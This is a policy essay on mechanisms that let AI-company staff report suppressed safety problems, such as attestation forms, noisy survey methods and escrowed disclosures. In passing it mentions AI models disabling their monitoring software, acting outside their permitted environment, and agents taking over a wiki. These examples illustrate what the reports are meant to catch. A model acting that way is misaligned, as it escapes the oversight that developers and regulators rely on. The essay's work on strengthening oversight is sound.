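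When a company changes its auditor, it must report the change within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for announcing major events. It must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any serious disagreement about accounting or the scope of the audit over roughly the past two years. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and publish the letter. A company that invents a harmless reason for the change therefore risks having the former auditor contradict it publicly.

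Directors have a similar right. If one resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows this, the company must describe the disagreement on the form. It must also publish any letter the director has written about the disagreement. In 2006, Tom Perkins left Hewlett-Packard's board in anger over how the company had investigated leaks to the press, and the company announced his departure without giving the reason. The SEC later found that Hewlett-Packard had broken the rule and ordered it not to do so again, but did not fine it.

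For most executives who are not directors, the form requires only the fact and date of departure. If a head of safety resigned from a publicly traded AI company because it had ignored her warnings, the company would not have to give her reasons and might not have to report her departure. A lab version could extend the director's rule to a few named safety posts. The company would give the overseer a reason for the departure, and the person leaving would confirm or dispute it.

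In November 2002 the SEC tried to go further with lawyers by proposing to make "noisy withdrawal", which professional rules sometimes allow, compulsory in serious cases. A lawyer who found evidence of a major violation would first report it up the company's hierarchy. Further duties would follow if the company did not respond adequately and the violation was ongoing or imminent and likely to cause substantial financial harm. An outside lawyer would then have to resign, tell the SEC that she had left for "professional considerations", and disown any document she had helped to file that she now thought misleading. An in-house lawyer could keep her job but would still have to disown the document and notify the SEC.

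Lawyers strongly resisted, arguing that clients would stop being frank with someone who might have to alert the regulator, and so would lose advice that could have kept them within the law. They also thought the rule would conflict with state confidentiality rules and with legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients. And a lawyer who misread the evidence could greatly harm an innocent company, because everyone would understand what her notice meant. In January 2003 the SEC adopted the duty to report up the hierarchy but postponed the rest. It suggested that the company could announce the lawyer's withdrawal instead, but it never adopted either version. Its final rules allow but do not require lawyers to disclose confidential information to the SEC in some serious cases.

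The argument about frankness applies to lab staff too, though less strongly. Managers might stop inviting a safety engineer to meetings if she had to report what she heard to a regulator. But a company can seek legal advice elsewhere, or do without it, more easily than it can build a frontier model without anyone seeing the test results. Most conversations between engineers also have no protection equivalent to legal privilege. The danger of a vague alarm is just as serious, and an attestation can reduce it by having the engineer describe what happened rather than only state whether she has left.

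### A sample attestation for an AI company

The following form is an illustration with invented numbers. A regulator requires a company of 3,000 people to adopt it. The chief executive and head of safety sign, as do 150 staff with access to the results of dangerous-capability tests or to the log of security incidents. They sign every quarter, and again in the week before the company releases a major new model or starts using one widely inside the company.

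| Question | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| "Since my last statement, has the company done anything its published safety framework rules out, or skipped anything the framework promises? Include departures that management approved." | Broken commitments that someone has quietly authorised |
| "Do I know of a test result on a dangerous capability, or on a model evading control, that anyone has withheld, altered or delayed, or left out of a report that should have included it?" | Suppressed test results |
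| "Do I know of an incident in which a model acted outside its permitted environment, or someone gained unauthorised access to a model, that the company has not reported to the regulator?" | Unreported incidents |
| "Has anyone removed my access to test results or incident records, or asked me to change an answer on this form?" | Attempts to keep signers ignorant or silent |

A signer can answer "none known", describe an exception or decline to answer. A signer who describes an exception gives the date, a short account and the location of the relevant record, but no attack prompts, source code or copied files. This resembles the narrow reports that courts have found easiest to protect.

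Answers go directly to a small office at the regulator, where staff must keep them secret. Managers can see that a form has arrived but not what it contains. The office checks whether several employees have described the same problem, then tells the board's independent directors about it without naming the employees. If the directors have not dealt with the problem within ten working days, the office can demand the records. The public learns only whether the company completed the round of attestations.

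Chief executives and staff should sign different forms. The chief executive should also certify, as under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, that she has set up a system to bring these problems to her attention. A junior engineer cannot certify that, and her form covers only what she knows.

A knowingly false answer carries a fine. If the attestation goes to a US federal agency, a deliberate lie about something material is already a crime, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison. A good-faith mistake carries no penalty, because an engineer who feared prison for forgetting a meeting would report every trivial fault to protect herself.

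The form would cost the company fairly little. If each of the 150 staff spends half an hour on it each quarter, they spend 300 hours a year. For comparison, in 2002 the SEC estimated that certification would add five hours to each foreign company's annual report. The expensive part of Sarbanes-Oxley was the outside review of controls under section 404, which drew so many complaints that regulators relaxed it in 2007. Coates and Srinivasan report that in a later SEC survey, most respondents said the changes had cut their costs by a quarter or more. A lab regulator could start with the signed forms and order an outside review only where the answers justify one.

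Such a form might have exposed the takeover of the German wiki by OpenAI's agents sooner. Within three months, any signer who knew about it would have had to report it, decline to answer or lie to a regulator. But the agents used the wiki for only about two months, so a report might still have come too late to stop them.

### Underlined statements

In the 2018 blog post "Honest organizations", Paul Christiano proposed underlined statements, to which staff could anonymously attach public caveats. The proposal relies on staff objections instead of penalties.

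Suppose a company underlines the sentence "We completed all our planned bioweapons tests before release," and an employee adds, "We ran 40 of the 200 planned tests." The public learns at once what is wrong with the statement, and the employee does not have to resign or find a reporter. Since the company runs the system, it has presumably agreed that staff may attach caveats, which removes most of the conflict with their confidentiality duties. The system would still need a rule against revealing technical secrets, and an independent editor to apply it, since the company might otherwise use the rule to delete criticism.

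The main attraction of periodic attestations is that one honest person may be enough to flag a false statement. Suppose nine people know that an underlined statement is false, and each independently has a 20% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is then 87%. If they doubt that the system is anonymous and each person's chance falls to 3%, the chance of at least one objection falls to 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show why outsiders could be reassured by a statement without caveats only if staff trusted the system.

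Employees may also add anonymous caveats because they are mistaken or aggrieved. If one in 1,000 employees attached a groundless caveat to each statement, a company of 3,000 would average three per statement, and the public could not easily tell them from a valid one. Groundless objections are easier to identify in an attestation because its reader knows who objected and can check the records. But a reader at a regulator may be slow or too close to the industry, while a public caveat reaches everybody.

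The company also chooses which statements to underline, so it could underline only those that are hard to dispute, such as "We take security seriously", and not its important promises. Customers could reasonably ask why, particularly if the company had underlined a promise last year and no longer did. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the statements itself, for instance all the commitments in the company's published safety framework. California already has rules against false safety statements by large developers, and caveats from staff could help the state decide which statements to investigate.

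### Ways round the form

The phrase "to my knowledge" protects honest signers but also rewards people who avoid finding out. Removing it would make staff guarantee facts they can't check, and many would refuse to sign or attach pages of reservations. It is better to keep the phrase and ask executives what they did to find out, such as which test reports they read and which team leaders they questioned. This takes more of their time but makes deliberate ignorance easier to prove. Junior staff should have no such duty, because it would encourage them to search systems they have no permission to open.

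A company could also exploit narrow wording. If a question covers only "tests", managers can call an alarming run an "experiment" and tell staff it doesn't count. The regulator could add a broad final question, such as "Is there anything else about safety that the regulator would want to know?" This would catch more, but also bring in complaints about pay and office politics. A false "no" would also be hard to punish, because people disagree about what a regulator would want to know. False answers to the broad question should therefore carry no penalty, and the regulator should revise the specific questions each year as companies find ways round them.

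A more serious problem is that a company can keep signers ignorant. Suppose it asks 40 managers to sign, but only nine engineers, none of them managers, have seen the failed test. All 40 can truthfully answer "none known". The sample form avoids this by requiring signers to be chosen from the records of who has access to test results. Managers could respond by restricting access to a few loyal people, so the form also includes a question about whether anyone has lost access. The drawback is that the regulator then needs an up-to-date list of everyone who can see the company's most sensitive results, which it would have to guard from spies.

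After several uneventful quarters, people may also tick "none known" out of habit. The form could ask every signer to name the most worrying result she saw that quarter, even if the company had dealt with it properly. She would then have to think about the question, and a report of a serious problem would stand out less among the other forms. But the form would take longer to complete and would fill the regulator's files with sensitive material.

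Spot checks are cheaper than checking every form. Suppose the regulator compares a random 5% of forms with the company's records every quarter. A single false form has a 5% chance of being selected, but if all nine people who saw a failed test deny it, the chance of selecting at least one of their forms is 37%. The check works only if the company has kept a record of the test, so destroying records would need its own penalty.

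Confidential answers do not fully protect the signer from her employer. If the regulator asks the company about a test that only nine people saw, managers will suspect those nine. The regulator could wait until its next routine inspection to request the records, but a dangerous model might be released in the meantime. Adding random noise to the answers could hide who reported a problem, but the regulator would lose details it needs. The sample form offers better protection by requiring all nine to answer. An employee who reports a problem can then say that the law left her no choice, so she did not volunteer to make trouble.

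A manager who expects a damaging answer could dismiss the employee before the signing date. To address this, every signer would answer the same questions on an exit form within ten days of leaving. The company would have to tell the regulator about each departure and could not make severance pay or equity depend on the answers. Some people who leave on bad terms would exaggerate, and the regulator would spend time on their complaints. The regulator could reduce this problem by asking where the relevant records are kept and applying the same penalty for lies as in the periodic attestations.

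The exit form could also follow the 8-K rule for auditors: the company would state its reason for the dismissal, and the employee would reply. In the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, such a form would have given both accounts to someone with the power to check them.

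## Reports that protect each sender with random noise

If seven members of an eight-person team sign their attestations and the eighth declines, the manager knows who declined. Even if the forms are confidential, he has only eight suspects once the regulator starts asking questions. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, made the same point about police officers on patrol, whose conduct only one colleague sees. They cited studies in which stronger promises of anonymity did little to make people more willing to report.

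In these reports, everyone answers a yes-or-no question, and chance decides a known share of the answers. An overseer can still estimate how many people have a concern, but a "yes" beside an engineer's name doesn't prove that she has one.

### Randomised response

The oldest method of this kind was meant for surveys on embarrassing subjects. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed giving each person a spinner that points to group A with a known probability, such as 75%, and otherwise to group B. The person spins it in private and says only whether it points to their own group. The interviewer can't see the spinner, so a "yes" could come from a member of either group. But because the interviewer knows the spinner's odds, they can estimate the size of each group from the share of yeses over many interviews.

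This privacy makes the estimate less precise. For a population split evenly between the two groups, Warner calculated that a survey using a 75% spinner needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful answers to a direct question. The extra interviews can still be worthwhile, because asking more people directly does not correct for those who lie.

A later variant, the forced answer, is easier to explain. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a person rolls a die, says "yes" if it lands on one or two, and otherwise tells the truth. DRZE's *Randomized response* describes a doping survey that used birthdays instead of a die. Anyone whose mother was born between January and April had to answer "yes", and the researchers knew what share of births fall in those months.

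Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer asks 100 lab staff whether they know of a serious hidden safety problem. Each must answer "yes" with a probability of 0.25 and otherwise answers truthfully. Ten of them have a concern, and all ten say "yes". So do about a quarter of the other 90, which makes 32.5 yeses on average. The overseer sees only the total and works backwards:

estimated share = (share of yeses − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = (0.325 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 10%

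Only 10 of the 32.5 yeses, about 31%, reflect real concerns, so an engineer whose answer leaks can point out that most yeses come from chance.

The estimate is rough, however. If we treat the 100 people as a random sample, its standard error (how far such estimates typically fall from the truth) is √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 100) ÷ 0.75, or about six percentage points, so the overseer could not confidently rule out that nobody has a concern. With 20 respondents, the standard error grows to 14 points. The evidence is weakest in small teams, which most need protection. In a team of eight, the chance that three or more people say "yes" is 32% if nobody has a concern and 56% if one person does.

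### Who controls the noise

Randomised response depends on people following the instructions. Someone whose die roll requires a "yes" has a reason to disobey, because the answer makes her look like a complainer. If everyone without a concern says "no" whatever they roll, only people with a concern say "yes", and the noise no longer protects them. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many respondents disobey in this way.

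In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder (2024) prefer hard garbling, in which the surveyor's system changes a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes". The arithmetic is the same as for randomised response, but nobody can opt out of the noise. In their laboratory experiments, hard garbling worked better than direct questions. Randomised response also did better than their theory had predicted, so it may be good enough for a single survey. It is riskier for a quarterly one, because staff have time to learn that saying "no" is always safer.

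The surveyor can also fix the number of random yeses in advance. Suppose the 100 people in the example are the company's whole staff, so that noise is the only source of error. Choosing exactly 25 of them at random to be recorded as "yes" cuts the standard error from about 5.5 points to 1.7. But it weakens the protection. If a team of eight always has exactly two random yeses, a manager who sees three knows that somebody really complained.

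### Why acting on every report silences people

Even a secret answer is little use if the overseer's response reveals who sent it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel modelled this problem with an overseer, a manager who may misbehave, and an employee who would know about it. The overseer first commits to how often it will investigate with and without a report. The manager never sees the report, but he sees any investigation and can threaten to punish the employee if one happens.

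If the overseer investigates only after a report, an investigation proves that the employee talked, so the manager can threaten her with something ruinous if one occurs. The threat keeps her silent, no investigation comes, and he never has to carry it out. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the published version of the theory, states, "Principals that are too responsive to information shut down communication channels."

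The manager has more to lose from his threat if the overseer also investigates some teams that nobody has reported. To keep his word, he has to punish the employee after these investigations too, even though she kept quiet. At a lab, that might mean losing a skilled engineer and facing a lawsuit for retaliation. If unprompted investigations are common enough, the threat does him more harm than good, and she can report.

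Unprompted investigations also make it harder for him to tell whether she reported him. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he thinks there is a 10% chance she did, and that the overseer investigates 80% of reported teams.

| Share of unreported teams investigated | Manager's belief that she reported, once an investigation starts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 31% |

The ratio between the two rates of investigation protects her. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise an overseer to lower that ratio until people start to complain, and then to raise both rates in proportion. In their model, a fall in complaints at this stage means that misbehaviour has fallen by at least as much. A single count of complaints doesn't show how much misbehaviour there is, because a count of zero could come from a well-run team or from one whose members are afraid to complain.

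In their model, the overseer may also do best by ignoring some reports, since it can then keep the same ratio while investigating fewer innocent teams. That would be hard to defend if an ignored report concerned a dangerous AI model. The two economists accept that a government may prefer to act on every report, but it would then need more unprompted investigations to provide the same cover.

British accounting offers a suggestive example. Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked companies' published accounts, investigated only after a complaint, so when it investigated a company, people could suspect the company's own auditor of having complained. The panel then began to check between 180 and 270 companies a year without waiting for a complaint, and complaints rose from about four a year to about 50. Other things changed too, including accounting standards across Europe,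 so the new policy may not explain the whole rise.

### The experiment in Bangladesh

The first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory took place at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Boudreau and colleagues had interviewers telephone workers outside working hours and ask whether, in the past year, their line supervisor had threatened them, physically harmed them or sexually harassed them. The team surveyed 2,245 workers and analysed 2,143 of the interviews. They dropped almost all of the others because one interviewer had not followed the procedure.

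Some workers, chosen at random, answered direct questions. For the others, the system changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes", with the number of changes fixed in advance. The interviewer explained that the system would record at least one in every five answers as "yes", so nobody who reported a problem would be the only one. The results below exclude the random yeses.

| Type of harassment | Reported under direct questions | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
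|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

Garbling increased reporting the most, in relative terms, for the two kinds of harassment that workers were least willing to report directly. The researchers also tried making friendlier conversation before the questions and leaving out questions that identified the worker's team and supervisor, but neither change had a clear effect on its own.

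The workers may have responded to the interviewer's script, which told them that the system made it "safe to report an issue", rather than to the noise. Two checks suggest that the noise mattered. About 9% of the workers in the garbled group got at least one question about the method wrong, but the increases remained between 3.6 and 3.8 points when the researchers counted all of those workers as having said "no". The researchers also asked everyone directly about another sensitive subject, supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. The garbled group was no more likely to say "yes" to this question, though it might have been if the script had simply made people more trusting.

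Boudreau and colleagues concede that this doesn't settle the matter. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a larger trial with 5,377 workers, reports that they had since replicated the main result. The new trial compares a 20% rate of noise with a 1% rate. If 1% works as well, workers may value even slight deniability, and an overseer could collect much cleaner data. The researchers also ask about fatal accidents and can check the answers against newspaper reports to find out whether garbling leads people to report things that didn't happen.

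In the Bangladesh data, among teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, only about 8% had a second worker who did. A rule that required several reporters before action would have missed most of these cases.

### Noise at an AI company

Harassment at the plants was common, and each victim knew about it firsthand, but a hidden danger at an AI company may be a single event seen by very few people. Suppose nine people at a company of 3,000 know of a suppressed test result, all nine say "yes", and the system changes 20% of other people's answers. The overseer's chance of noticing depends mainly on whom it asks.

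| Who answers | How the system picks the random yeses | Yeses if nobody has a concern | Yeses if nine people do | Typical variation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 staff | Separately for each person | 600 | 607 | 22 |
| 150 staff with access to test results | Separately for each person | 30 | 37 | 5 |
| The same 150 | Exactly 30 people, chosen in advance | 30 | 37 | 1 or less |

Seven extra yeses are lost in the random variation of a company-wide survey and only faintly detectable in a survey of the 150 people with access. If the number of random yeses in the smaller survey is fixed, the extra seven are unmistakable. Fixing the number is probably the better choice for a lab, as long as the group is large enough to protect each sender. Even then, 31 yeses would prove only that at least one person chose to answer yes, and that person might be mistaken or have a grudge. Chassang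 and Zehnder found that false accusations slightly but persistently biased the estimates in their experiments.

Random noise can hide a yes-or-no answer but not a technical description. If an engineer writes that the model switched off its monitoring software in 12 of 100 trials, no random process could plausibly have produced that sentence, and her manager will know which team ran the trials. The overseer could instead ask several yes-or-no questions, such as whether results were withheld or incidents went unreported. The answers would narrow the search but wouldn't tell the overseer what happened.

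Asking the same question every quarter also weakens the protection. If nine of the 150 have a concern, an engineer whose leaked record shows a single "yes" has a 24% chance of being one of them. If the system draws fresh noise each time, four yeses in a row raise that chance to about 98%. The operator could avoid this by reusing each person's random result every quarter, but then a change from "no" to "yes" would stand out.

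Adding noise also removes the penalty for lying, which is the main strength of a signed attestation, because nobody can prosecute an engineer for a false answer that a computer may have written. The overseer can't call her to ask what she meant, either. It therefore makes sense to ask the garbled question in a separate survey and leave the signed form as it is.

Hard garbling also requires staff to trust that the operator really changes some answers and doesn't keep a list of the originals, whereas an engineer who rolls a die can see the randomness for herself. In Bangladesh, an independent research institute made the calls, but the interviewer still heard each worker's real answer. Few engineers would trust software run by their own employer, so a regulator or an outside body with a reputation to protect would have to run it and let independent experts inspect the code.

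Managers can't easily enforce an order to answer "no", because anyone who disobeys can blame the computer. But they could get loyal employees to answer "yes". If 30 did so every quarter, the count would stay high whatever happened, and the regulator might learn to ignore it. The company could also play down a genuine rise. If about 28 of 37 yeses came from people with no concern, a spokesperson could truthfully say that a computer had generated most of them. The regulator should therefore publish its estimate of the number of real concerns with the margin of error, and decide before the survey what count will make it act.

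### Acting on a raised count

A raised count justifies only a modest response. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that a garbled complaint could lead to training for a manager or a more thorough annual review, but not to dismissal. Harsh consequences may also make reports less informative, as they do in the model in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) when accusations are pooled under the threat of a large punishment. At a lab, a raised count could reasonably lead to an inspection of test records and incident logs, but it would be weak grounds for blocking a release.

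Suppose the regulator asks the 150 staff with access, lets the system decide separately whether to change each "no", and inspects whenever it counts 38 or more yeses. It would inspect about 7% of the time when nobody had a concern, and a little under half the time when nine people did. The unnecessary inspections would serve as the unprompted investigations that Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend, because a manager who sees inspectors arrive can't be sure that anyone on his staff said "yes". To catch more of the real cases, the regulator could add some routine inspections at companies with ordinary counts, which would also make an inspection weaker evidence that someone said "yes".

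Once inside, the inspectors should spend about the same time interviewing each person with access to the relevant tests. An engineer who said "yes" can then explain in private what she saw, while her colleagues, including those whose "yes" came from the computer, have the same interview.

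## Escrowed disclosures

In an escrowed disclosure, an employee leaves a full report with a third party, called the agent. The report can describe what the employee saw, while a garbled survey can show a regulator only that several engineers are worried. Businesses have long used this arrangement for software. A developer leaves a custom program's source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt.

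A version for AI labs would have five steps:

1. The employee writes a short account of the hazard, with dates and the location of the records.
2. She deposits it with the agent, who checks that she works or used to work at the company.
3. She chooses a release condition, or accepts the agent's standard one, and names the overseer who should receive the report.
4. The agent watches for the condition, for example by comparing each new deposit with earlier ones.
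5. If the condition occurs, the agent sends the report to the overseer. If it doesn't, the agent keeps holding the report or destroys it on an agreed date.

### Why nobody wants to go first

Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, developed the theory with sexual harassment in mind. They borrowed an image from economics of hungry penguins at the edge of an ice floe, each unwilling to dive first in case a killer whale is waiting. Someone who accuses a harasser alone risks retaliation and may not convince anyone. She may also doubt that what happened to her counts as harassment until she hears that others objected to the same behaviour. An engineer who has seen one odd test result could likewise doubt that it matters.

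An engineer who went first might also fear for her job. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026 for what it called rule-breaking. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he learned that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two others (2026).

An escrow depositor doesn't know whether she is the first, but she knows her report won't go forward alone. The reports are also more convincing when they come out, because an investigator has less reason to suspect copying if two people describe the same conduct and neither knew about the other's deposit. Doleac (2026), in *A Terrible Human Problem*, adds that people may be more willing to report if they know that doing so could stop a repeat offender.

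Escrows can also backfire, because some people who would have complained openly will deposit a report instead, and that report may never be matched with another. Ayres and Unkovic explored this with a simple simulation of professors who each harass between one and four students, in which the escrow opened the reports after two deposits. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow, that 5% of those would switch to the escrow if there were one, and that 15% of the victims who would otherwise stay silent would also use it.

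| | Without escrow | With escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harassing professor faces investigation | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| The same, if he harassed only one student | 10% | 9.5% |
| The same, if he harassed four | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Average chance if 70% of victims would complain directly | 94.6% | 93.8% |

Almost 75% of the deposits in the main simulation went unmatched. With a threshold of three, the figure rose to 97%. The inputs came from informally asking professors and students, so the results show only that an escrow can help under plausible conditions. It helps most where few people would speak openly and several know about the same wrongdoing. Few people at AI companies would probably speak openly, but whether several know about the same wrongdoing depends on the hazard.

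### Choosing the release condition

| The report opens when | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else reports the same hazard | The overseer gets two independent accounts | A hazard that only one person saw stays hidden |
| A set number of people report anything about the company | It can reveal a pattern of carelessness | The reports may not support one another |
| A date arrives | Nobody can block it by staying silent | The report may come too late, or after the company has fixed the problem |
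| A public event occurs, such as a model's launch | The overseer gets the report when it matters most | The company controls the timing, and people may dispute whether the event has occurred |
| The company dismisses the depositor | Dismissing her no longer buys silence | An unrelated dismissal opens it too, and using it as a threat could look like blackmail |

A depositor can combine release conditions. An engineer might ask the agent to open her report when a second one arrives or when the company announces a launch date, whichever comes first.

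Raising the threshold by one report can make it much less likely to be met. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six people saw a hazard and each independently has a 40% chance of depositing a report. The chance of no reports is 4.7% (0.6⁶) and the chance of exactly one is 18.7% (6 × 0.4 × 0.6⁵), so a threshold of two is met about 77% of the time. The chance of exactly two is 31%, so a threshold of three is met only about 46% of the time.

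| People who saw the hazard | Threshold of two | Threshold of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 35% | 6% |
| 6 | 77% | 46% |
| 9 | 93% | 77% |

If each of the six instead had a 5% chance of reporting openly, an overseer would hear from at least one of them 26% of the time. The escrow does much better. But if each had more than about a 22% chance of reporting openly, an escrow that replaced open reports would do worse.

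The calculation also assumes that the six decide independently, but colleagues on one team talk to each other and fear the same manager. If they all deposited or all stayed silent, the chance of release would be 40% at either threshold.

*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) proposes letting each depositor set her own threshold. Suppose three people report the same hazard and want groups of at least two, three and five. The agent releases no reports, because no group is large enough for all its members. If a fourth person joins and asks for a group of three, the agent releases her report and those of the people who wanted two and three, but keeps the report of the person who wanted five. Letting depositors choose might attract the most nervous employees. Ayres and Unkovic thought it would confuse depositors and lead to fewer investigations,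 so they preferred a fixed threshold, probably of two.

They also thought a depositor should be able to turn her report into an open complaint at any time, but not withdraw it for the first year or two. Otherwise people might deposit a report just to see whether it matched, then take it back.

### Callisto's matching system

Callisto, a US non-profit, has run the best-documented escrow of this kind since 2015. Its first version let students save a time-stamped account of a sexual assault, send it to their university, or have the university notified only if another student named the same person. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, students sent 13.7% of completed records to their university and entered 30.1% into the matching system. In that system, 15% of entries matched another that year, and 10% had matched since the launch.

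The same report found that survivors who visited the website were six times more likely to report an assault than those who did not. This is weak evidence that the website caused them to report, since people already thinking about reporting were probably more likely to visit it.

Relying on universities caused problems for Callisto. The New York Health Foundation, which funded a pilot, described contract delays that made Callisto replace the colleges it had planned to work with. Callisto's head, Tracy DeTomasi, said in *Interview with Tracy DeTomasi (Callisto)* (Harris, 2023) that the university offices handling such complaints often lacked money and did not want to be the first to try something new. Survivors also wanted an option before going to those offices, which many did not trust.

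Callisto therefore built a version that universities don't control. A survivor enters their contact details, the state where the assault happened and something that identifies the offender, such as a phone number or social media account. Callisto accepts entries only from survivors themselves. When two entries match, a lawyer reviews them and contacts each survivor separately, and the survivors decide what to do next. About 45 campuses had access in July 2023. That autumn, according to Callisto's *Our Impact*, it opened the system to every US college, and some matches have since involved three or more survivors.

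About 15% of entries also matched in the new version's two-year pilot. DeTomasi said success was hard to measure because the encryption keeps Callisto from knowing who its users are. So nobody can say how many matches led to an investigation, or how many matched people would have come forward anyway. Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault*, an outside listing of campus programmes, rates the evidence as "Emerging".

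The match rate suggests that a 40% chance of depositing may be far too optimistic. Callisto's designers cite an estimate that repeat offenders commit an average of six assaults while at college. If every named offender had harmed six people, a 15% match rate would mean that each victim had about a 3% chance of making an entry. Six equally reluctant lab witnesses would reach a threshold of two about 1% of the time. It would be unwise to plan on 77%, but the real figure for a lab could be much higher than 1%, because some of the people named in Callisto may have had only one victim and because lab colleagues can tell each other about an escrow.

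### Psst's safe for technology workers

Psst, a non-profit that helps technology and government workers share concerns, opened an online "safe" on 20 January 2025, according to TIME. AIWI's *Psst.org* lists it as open to current and former technology workers anywhere in the world. A depositor can ask for free legal help immediately, or ask Psst to get in touch only if someone else raises a similar concern. The safe accepts text but not files, which makes it harder for a company to trace a leak.

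Matching reports is harder for Psst than for Callisto, because a hazard has no unique identifier like a phone number. One engineer might write that the model disabled its monitoring software, and another that an oversight test went badly. An expert may recognize that both mean the same event, but a program that looks for identical text will not. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that in August 2025 Psst's staff were still matching reports themselves while they developed an algorithm. Depositors first answer some questions so that Psst's legal team can decide whether to decrypt a report.

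The agent also has to confirm that a depositor is an insider without learning more about her than necessary. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) has designed tools for this. Its *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* explains that an ordinary Facebook or Gmail login would reveal personal information to the login provider or the message's recipient. ASML's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a design in which a report stays encrypted until enough others arrive about the same company and subject.

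Columbia Journalism Review reported a "steady stream of submissions" in the safe's first few weeks. That shows some demand, but without counts of deposits and matches, outsiders can't tell whether the escrow works for technology workers any better than Callisto's does for students.

### Encryption instead of trust

A single escrow agent who can read every report could leak them, lose them or yield to pressure. Cryptographers have tried to build escrows that nobody can open early, using a method called secret sharing.

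*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin et al., 2018) uses a straight line on a graph to explain how two depositors unlock a report. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each depositor supplies one point on the line. Countless lines pass through a single point, so one point reveals nothing about the key, but two points determine the line. Suppose one depositor has the point (1, 10) and another has (2, 13). The line rises by 3 with each step to the right, so it crosses the axis at 7, which is the key. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes guessing the key hopeless.

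The two depositors' points must also fall on the same line, without either depositor telling anyone whom they are accusing. Each depositor's browser sends a disguised version of the offender's phone number to a server, which converts it into a code. The same number always produces the same code, but the server never sees the number. The browser then uses the code to create the line, so only people who name the same offender get points on the same line.

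To use this method, AI labs would need a standard label for each hazard, such as the company, the model and a category from a fixed list. If two witnesses chose different categories for the same hazard, their reports would not be matched. A short list would also make it easier for a spy to request the code for every possible hazard, break into the database and count the reports about each one. Arun and colleagues identified a similar weakness in Callisto's design.

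Arun and colleagues' system splits each report among several agents with different interests, perhaps a law firm, a university and a charity abroad. A group of fewer than half the agents learns nothing about a report or its author. Once enough reports match, the agents combine their pieces and send the reports to an overseer, with the authors' names. Employees would register when they joined the company, because registering later could look suspicious. The agents would also file meaningless reports at random times to hide the real ones. A prototype showed that the computing is practical, but it did not show that frightened employees would trust the system.

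An employee who wants only to prove later what she knew, and when, can use a much simpler tool, a hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a document. Changing one comma produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. An engineer could write, "On 3 March the model switched off its monitor in 12 of 100 trials," add a long random number so that nobody could guess the sentence and test it, and have an independent service record the hash with the date. If the company later denied that anyone had known, she could produce the sentence and the number, and anyone could recalculate the hash to check that it matches the record.

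A timestamped hash would prove that an employee's text existed on a given date, but not that it was true or that she wrote it. She could also record hashes of ten different predictions and reveal only the one that came true. A service that published how many hashes each person had recorded would expose this, unless she used several names. She must also keep the original text, and storing it at home could break a rule against taking confidential material off the premises.

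### Is a deposit a disclosure?

If the agent can read the report, the employee has disclosed it to the agent, even if the agent never tells anyone. A broad confidentiality clause like BofI's has no exception for sealed reports. While the report stays sealed, the company would struggle to prove much harm, but it could still dismiss her if it found out about the report.

An employee who escrows a report has a better argument that she hasn't disclosed anything if nobody can decrypt it, because nobody has learned anything from it. The company could answer that she used confidential information or removed it from the premises. And if a second report later caused hers to be opened, she could hardly deny having disclosed it, since she had arranged for that to happen. The cases on copied files and open reports don't settle these questions.

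An employee's legal risk depends heavily on who receives the report when the escrow opens, and an official is a much safer choice than a journalist. The safest arrangement is for the company's employment contracts or a law to permit escrow deposits.

If the agent is a lawyer, the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity can cover the engineer's confidential report, and legal privilege generally protects what she tells the lawyer to get advice. But a lawyer who merely stores an envelope may not be giving advice, so privilege might not apply. Giving existing company files to a lawyer also doesn't make them privileged. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts either, so if the company sued the engineer, its lawyers could still ask her under oath what she had seen.

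Privilege matters most if the company or a prosecutor subpoenas the agent. Rajan and colleagues reasoned that if any Callisto employee held a decryption key, a court could force Callisto to decrypt the reports and hand them over. Callisto's staff therefore hold no key to the identifying details. Only outside lawyers can decrypt these, and only after a match, when they receive them to advise the survivor. This design rests on the designers' reading of the law, and a judge might not agree that someone who has never spoken to a lawyer is already a client.

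A lawyer for several depositors can also face conflicts of interest, for example if one client wants to go to a regulator and another wants to stay hidden. Callisto reduces this problem by assigning each matched survivor a lawyer. The agent Ayres and Unkovic propose would represent no one and would owe depositors only the contractual duties to keep reports safe and confidential, look for matches and forward them in good faith. This simplifies the agent's job but probably gives up privilege.

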